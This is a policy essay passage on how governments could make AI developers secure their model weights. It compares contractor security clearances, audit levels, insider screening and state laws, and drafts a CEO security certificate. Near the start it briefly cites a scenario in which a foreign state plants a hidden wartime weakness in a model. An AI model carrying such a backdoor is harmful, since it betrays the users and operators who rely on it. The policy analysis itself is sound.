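Because developers own their model weights, they also have a reason to protect them that contractors don't have for classified information. A developer whose best model is stolen loses something it spent a fortune to make, but it doesn't bear the whole loss. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime. The weakness wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to pay for defenses against it.

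Nuclear power is a closer precedent for a sanction. Power companies own their reactors but can't run them without a license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. Mitch and colleagues point out that a contractor that doesn't depend on classified work can leave the NISP if the rules become too burdensome. An AI developer with many private customers could likewise give up government sales rather than accept strict conditions.

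Such conditions could still help. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can use several leading models through government-approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of government security controls to their own development systems. A purchasing rule could extend those controls to wherever developers keep their model weights.

Congress has considered stronger powers. In July 2026, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

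If a company stores its models insecurely, stopping it from training larger ones until it fixes the problem would be a better sanction than blocking a release, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. Mitch and colleagues include the power to stop training in their strictest proposal.

### Five developers and 12,500 facilities

DCSA has 479 staff for about 12,500 facilities, or about 26 facilities per staff member, so it has to rely partly on contractors' self-inspections. Khan counts roughly five leading AI developers, few enough for the government to inspect each one.

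Each of these AI developers is far larger and more complicated than a typical cleared facility. If inspecting one took as much work as 50 average DCSA reviews, inspecting five every year would take as much work as 250 reviews. DCSA completes about 14 reviews a year per field employee, so the inspections would require about 18 field employees.

Finding the right 18 people would be harder than funding their positions. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce office that evaluates AI models. With that budget, Khan expects the cost of experts to constrain CAISI more than computing power, since AI companies also want to hire them.

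Self-inspection would still be useful, because a company's own staff know where the copies of its models are and can check them every day. It also suits the many smaller developers. The strictest proposal from Mitch and colleagues sorts developers by the number of calculations used to train their models. Those below 10²³ would certify their own compliance, those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have yearly audits, and those above 10²⁶ would also face government attempts to break in. Contractor-style certification would be the main check only for developers whose models would probably do the least harm if stolen.

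### A year is a long time

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. If there is a 10% chance each month that a change makes a certificate's main statement untrue, the chance that the statement still holds is 73% after three months, 53% after six and 28% after a year.

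A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would help, but a new fault could still go unnoticed for months between them.

Setting a different inspection interval for each subject makes more sense than using one for all. The company's chain of command may change once a year, so a yearly check is enough. The list of people who can copy the model weights may change every day, and software can compare it with the list of approved staff every night. A new data center or partner that will hold weights should trigger an inspection before the weights arrive. Similarly, contractors must already report changes in their ownership or storage, in addition to making the yearly certification.

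### Insider threat duties without clearances

Most insider threat duties could apply to staff without clearances. An employer can require awareness training, log activity on its systems and tell employees to report suspicious behavior. Better log reviews might have caught Linwei Ding at Google, regardless of the result of any background check.

What a company can't do alone is search the government's records. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to get help with this:

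- The government could give full clearances to staff in sensitive positions. It would then keep checking them against criminal, financial and terrorism databases, but only US citizens would qualify.
- It could run a narrower check, for example for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and let the company decide what to do with the result. This could cover foreign staff but would need new legal authority.
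- The company could submit names and get back a simple pass or fail.

Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist in a similar way. The program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism before its legal authority lapsed in 2023. A watchlist is less likely to identify a researcher who is recruited by a foreign agency after joining the company, which may be the greater danger for an AI developer.

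Nevo proposes that CISA and DCSA design the screening together, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent for any exceptions to employment law. Screening could cause serious problems, because many leading AI researchers were born abroad and DCSA already has a backlog of investigations. If a strict rule drove good security engineers away, it could leave the weights less safe.

Reporting employees to the government is also harder without clearances. An AI developer that volunteered adverse information about an employee might not have a contractor's protection against defamation suits, and no agency would have a clearance to suspend. The developer could still call the FBI about a suspected theft. If an employee had debts or a drinking problem, a sensible company would offer help and perhaps limit the employee's access, but wouldn't report it to the government.

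### RAND's comparison

Mitch and colleagues looked at how the United States gets private organizations to protect sensitive data and dangerous facilities. They count seven sets of rules in their text but list eight in their table. The eight cover classified information, unclassified defense data, government cloud services, health records, payment cards, the electric grid, chemical plants and nuclear power. They also interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked for AI developers at the time.

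The paper concludes that self-attestation alone isn't enough to ensure compliance. Its main examples are audits of health care organizations and defense contractors, so most of its evidence is familiar. The wider comparison adds some useful detail. For instance, regulators seldom impose their harshest penalties and usually give an organization time to fix its faults first.

The report sets out four models for AI developers:

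| Model | How it would work | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security standards compulsory, and a government body inspects developers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers meet standards so that agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and accredits auditors | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
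| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures, and agencies share intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there was too little public data on companies' security to establish which kinds of regime work best. The order is plausible, since a company is more likely to follow a rule if somebody checks and can punish violations. But Congress can't use the table to estimate how much more security the first model would provide than the second.

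The NISP most resembles the second model, because companies join it to get government work. Copying it exactly would leave out any developer that doesn't want federal customers, no matter how dangerous its AI models are.

### How deep an audit has to go

An "independent audit" can mean a few weeks with one product or permanent access to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

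| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | Several systems, internal records and staff in many departments | $1 million or more | Faults outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
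| 3 | Several years | Anything in the company, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Anything, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it estimated that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Its cost figures are loose estimates. Some contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing.

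These audits cover the theft of weights, but a level 1 audit would be a weak check on it. The auditor looks mainly at one system and accepts most of what the company says, and the weights may be stored on another system. Level 2 is a more sensible minimum for weight security because its auditors compare the company's documents with its practice, as a good DCSA reviewer does.

Signed statements remain useful even with a level 2 audit, because auditors at that level still assume that the company isn't hiding whole systems from them. A certificate adds the most on this point, where the audit is weakest, because the chief executive can be asked to certify that no whole systems are hidden.

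### Help, audits or inspection

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers already have good reasons to protect their valuable property, and the money and expertise to do it. Strict rules might slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The government could help without regulating, for example by trying to break in and telling the company how it succeeded. CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency this way, while private testers typically spend two or three. Nevo wants the NSA and other agencies to run such exercises every quarter on strategically important AI systems, including attacks that use an employee's credentials.

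This would probably improve security more than any certificate could. But Nevo argues that market forces aren't enough, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The companies that most need the test may be the least willing to invite the government in. And if only the company sees the results, outsiders still have to trust what it says about its security.

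OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory outside checks. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to examine their internal controls and check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. Assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine the security of the most capable developers' models. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to sensitive weights, apparently even if nobody was hurt, which goes further than California's incident rule. But the proposal describes reportable incidents as "involving deployed models", so developers might not have to report a theft of weights before release.

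In September, Lehane repeated OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The rules would apply only to a "handful" of well-resourced developers. OpenAI also backed California bills on AI assessors and auditors. OpenAI would gain something from its federal plan, because a single set of rules would replace the states' frontier safety laws.

Illinois will require outside audits from 1 January 2028 under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be independent and must be given all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois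 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The main weakness in applying the model to AI developers is the lack of a common standard. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the Illinois audits test whether companies follow their own frameworks. A developer that promises little could therefore pass more easily than one that promises more. OpenAI's plan calls for common audit standards, but nobody has written them yet.

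Khan also objects to private audits because the company chooses and pays its auditor, and because hardly anyone is qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues respond with accreditation, limits on people moving between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors. These measures would help. In accounting, auditors paid by the companies they audit can still find many faults that the companies miss, though they overlook many too.

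Khan thinks government inspection might be faster to set up and more independent than private assessment. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle, as with cloud services, but not necessarily when there are only five. The government also has classified intelligence about likely attackers. The best argument against government inspection is that the government lacks people who know how the companies' systems work, and would have to hire many of them from those companies. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that the government can keep up with the technology.

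Government inspection, private inspection and self-certification could be combined. For the largest developers, a government office could lead the inspection and hire private specialists for the parts it can't do itself. The specialists would answer to the office instead of the developer. Smaller developers could certify themselves, with a few random inspections each year to deter false certifications.

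Any such system needs a rule for when the inspectors are late. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline to evaluate it. Contractors similarly keep their clearances while they wait for an overdue DCSA review. For weight security, a missed inspection could instead require an audit by a firm the agency chooses, so that a shortage of officials wouldn't leave a company unchecked.

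### A draft certificate

Suppose an agency had the power to inspect a developer. Its chief executive might sign something like this, with invented numbers:

1. Between 1 and 26 February 2027, our inspectors examined every system on the attached list. None of them manages those systems.
2. The list includes every copy of our unreleased weights, including backups and copies that other companies hold.
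3. On 26 February, 212 employees could copy those weights.
4. In the past 12 months, a second person approved every session in which an employee opened them.
5. The inspectors found 14 faults. We have corrected 11 and attach a deadline for each of the others.
6. I asked the heads of security, research and infrastructure in writing whether they knew of any theft of weights. I attach their complete answers.
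7. I attach every request for security staff or equipment that we refused or postponed this year.
8. We will tell you within five days if we learn that any statement above was wrong.
9. Our defenses would stop a criminal group with a budget of $1 million.
10. Our security is appropriate to the risks, and management fully supports it.

| Sentence | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| 1 | Access logs show that the inspectors never opened one of the systems |
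| 2 | Somebody finds a copy that isn't on the list |
| 3 | The permission records for that day give a different number |
| 4 | The storage log shows more sessions than approvals |
| 5 | The inspectors' report lists a fifteenth fault, or a "corrected" fault is still there |
| 6 | One of the three says the chief executive left out part of the answer |
| 7 | The security team's records contain another refused request |
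| 8 | An email shows that the company knew of an error for a month |
| 9 | A test team breaks in for less than $1 million |
| 10 | Nothing, unless the certificate defines "appropriate" and "supports" |

The second sentence is the most valuable and the hardest to sign. A large developer may have hundreds of copies of its weights, and one forgotten backup would make the statement false. A chief executive who refuses to sign it tells the agency that the company doesn't know where all its weights are.

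The third sentence is easy to check but doesn't establish whether 212 people are too many. It would be more useful the following year if the number had risen to 400 and nobody could explain why. The fifth sentence could even do harm if the agency treated a low number of faults as a good sign, because the easiest way to find fewer is to look less carefully. The agency should read the report before drawing any conclusion from the count.

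In the draft's sixth sentence, the chief executive describes the questions asked instead of saying that "to the best of my knowledge" there was no theft. To disprove a statement with that qualifier, an investigator would have to establish what the chief executive knew. The draft's wording requires the chief executive to ask, and makes it harder for the three managers to claim later that nobody asked.

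The ninth sentence can be disproved but never proved, since a test team that fails to disprove it may just have been unlucky or unskilled. It is worth including only if the agency intends to test it. The tenth sentence sounds the most reassuring but has no real content, and its wording is close to the weakest parts of the SMO's certification.

It also matters who receives the certificate. If the chief executive published the same ten sentences on the company's website but didn't send them to any agency, the federal law on false official statements probably wouldn't apply, and nobody outside the company would have the logs needed to check them.
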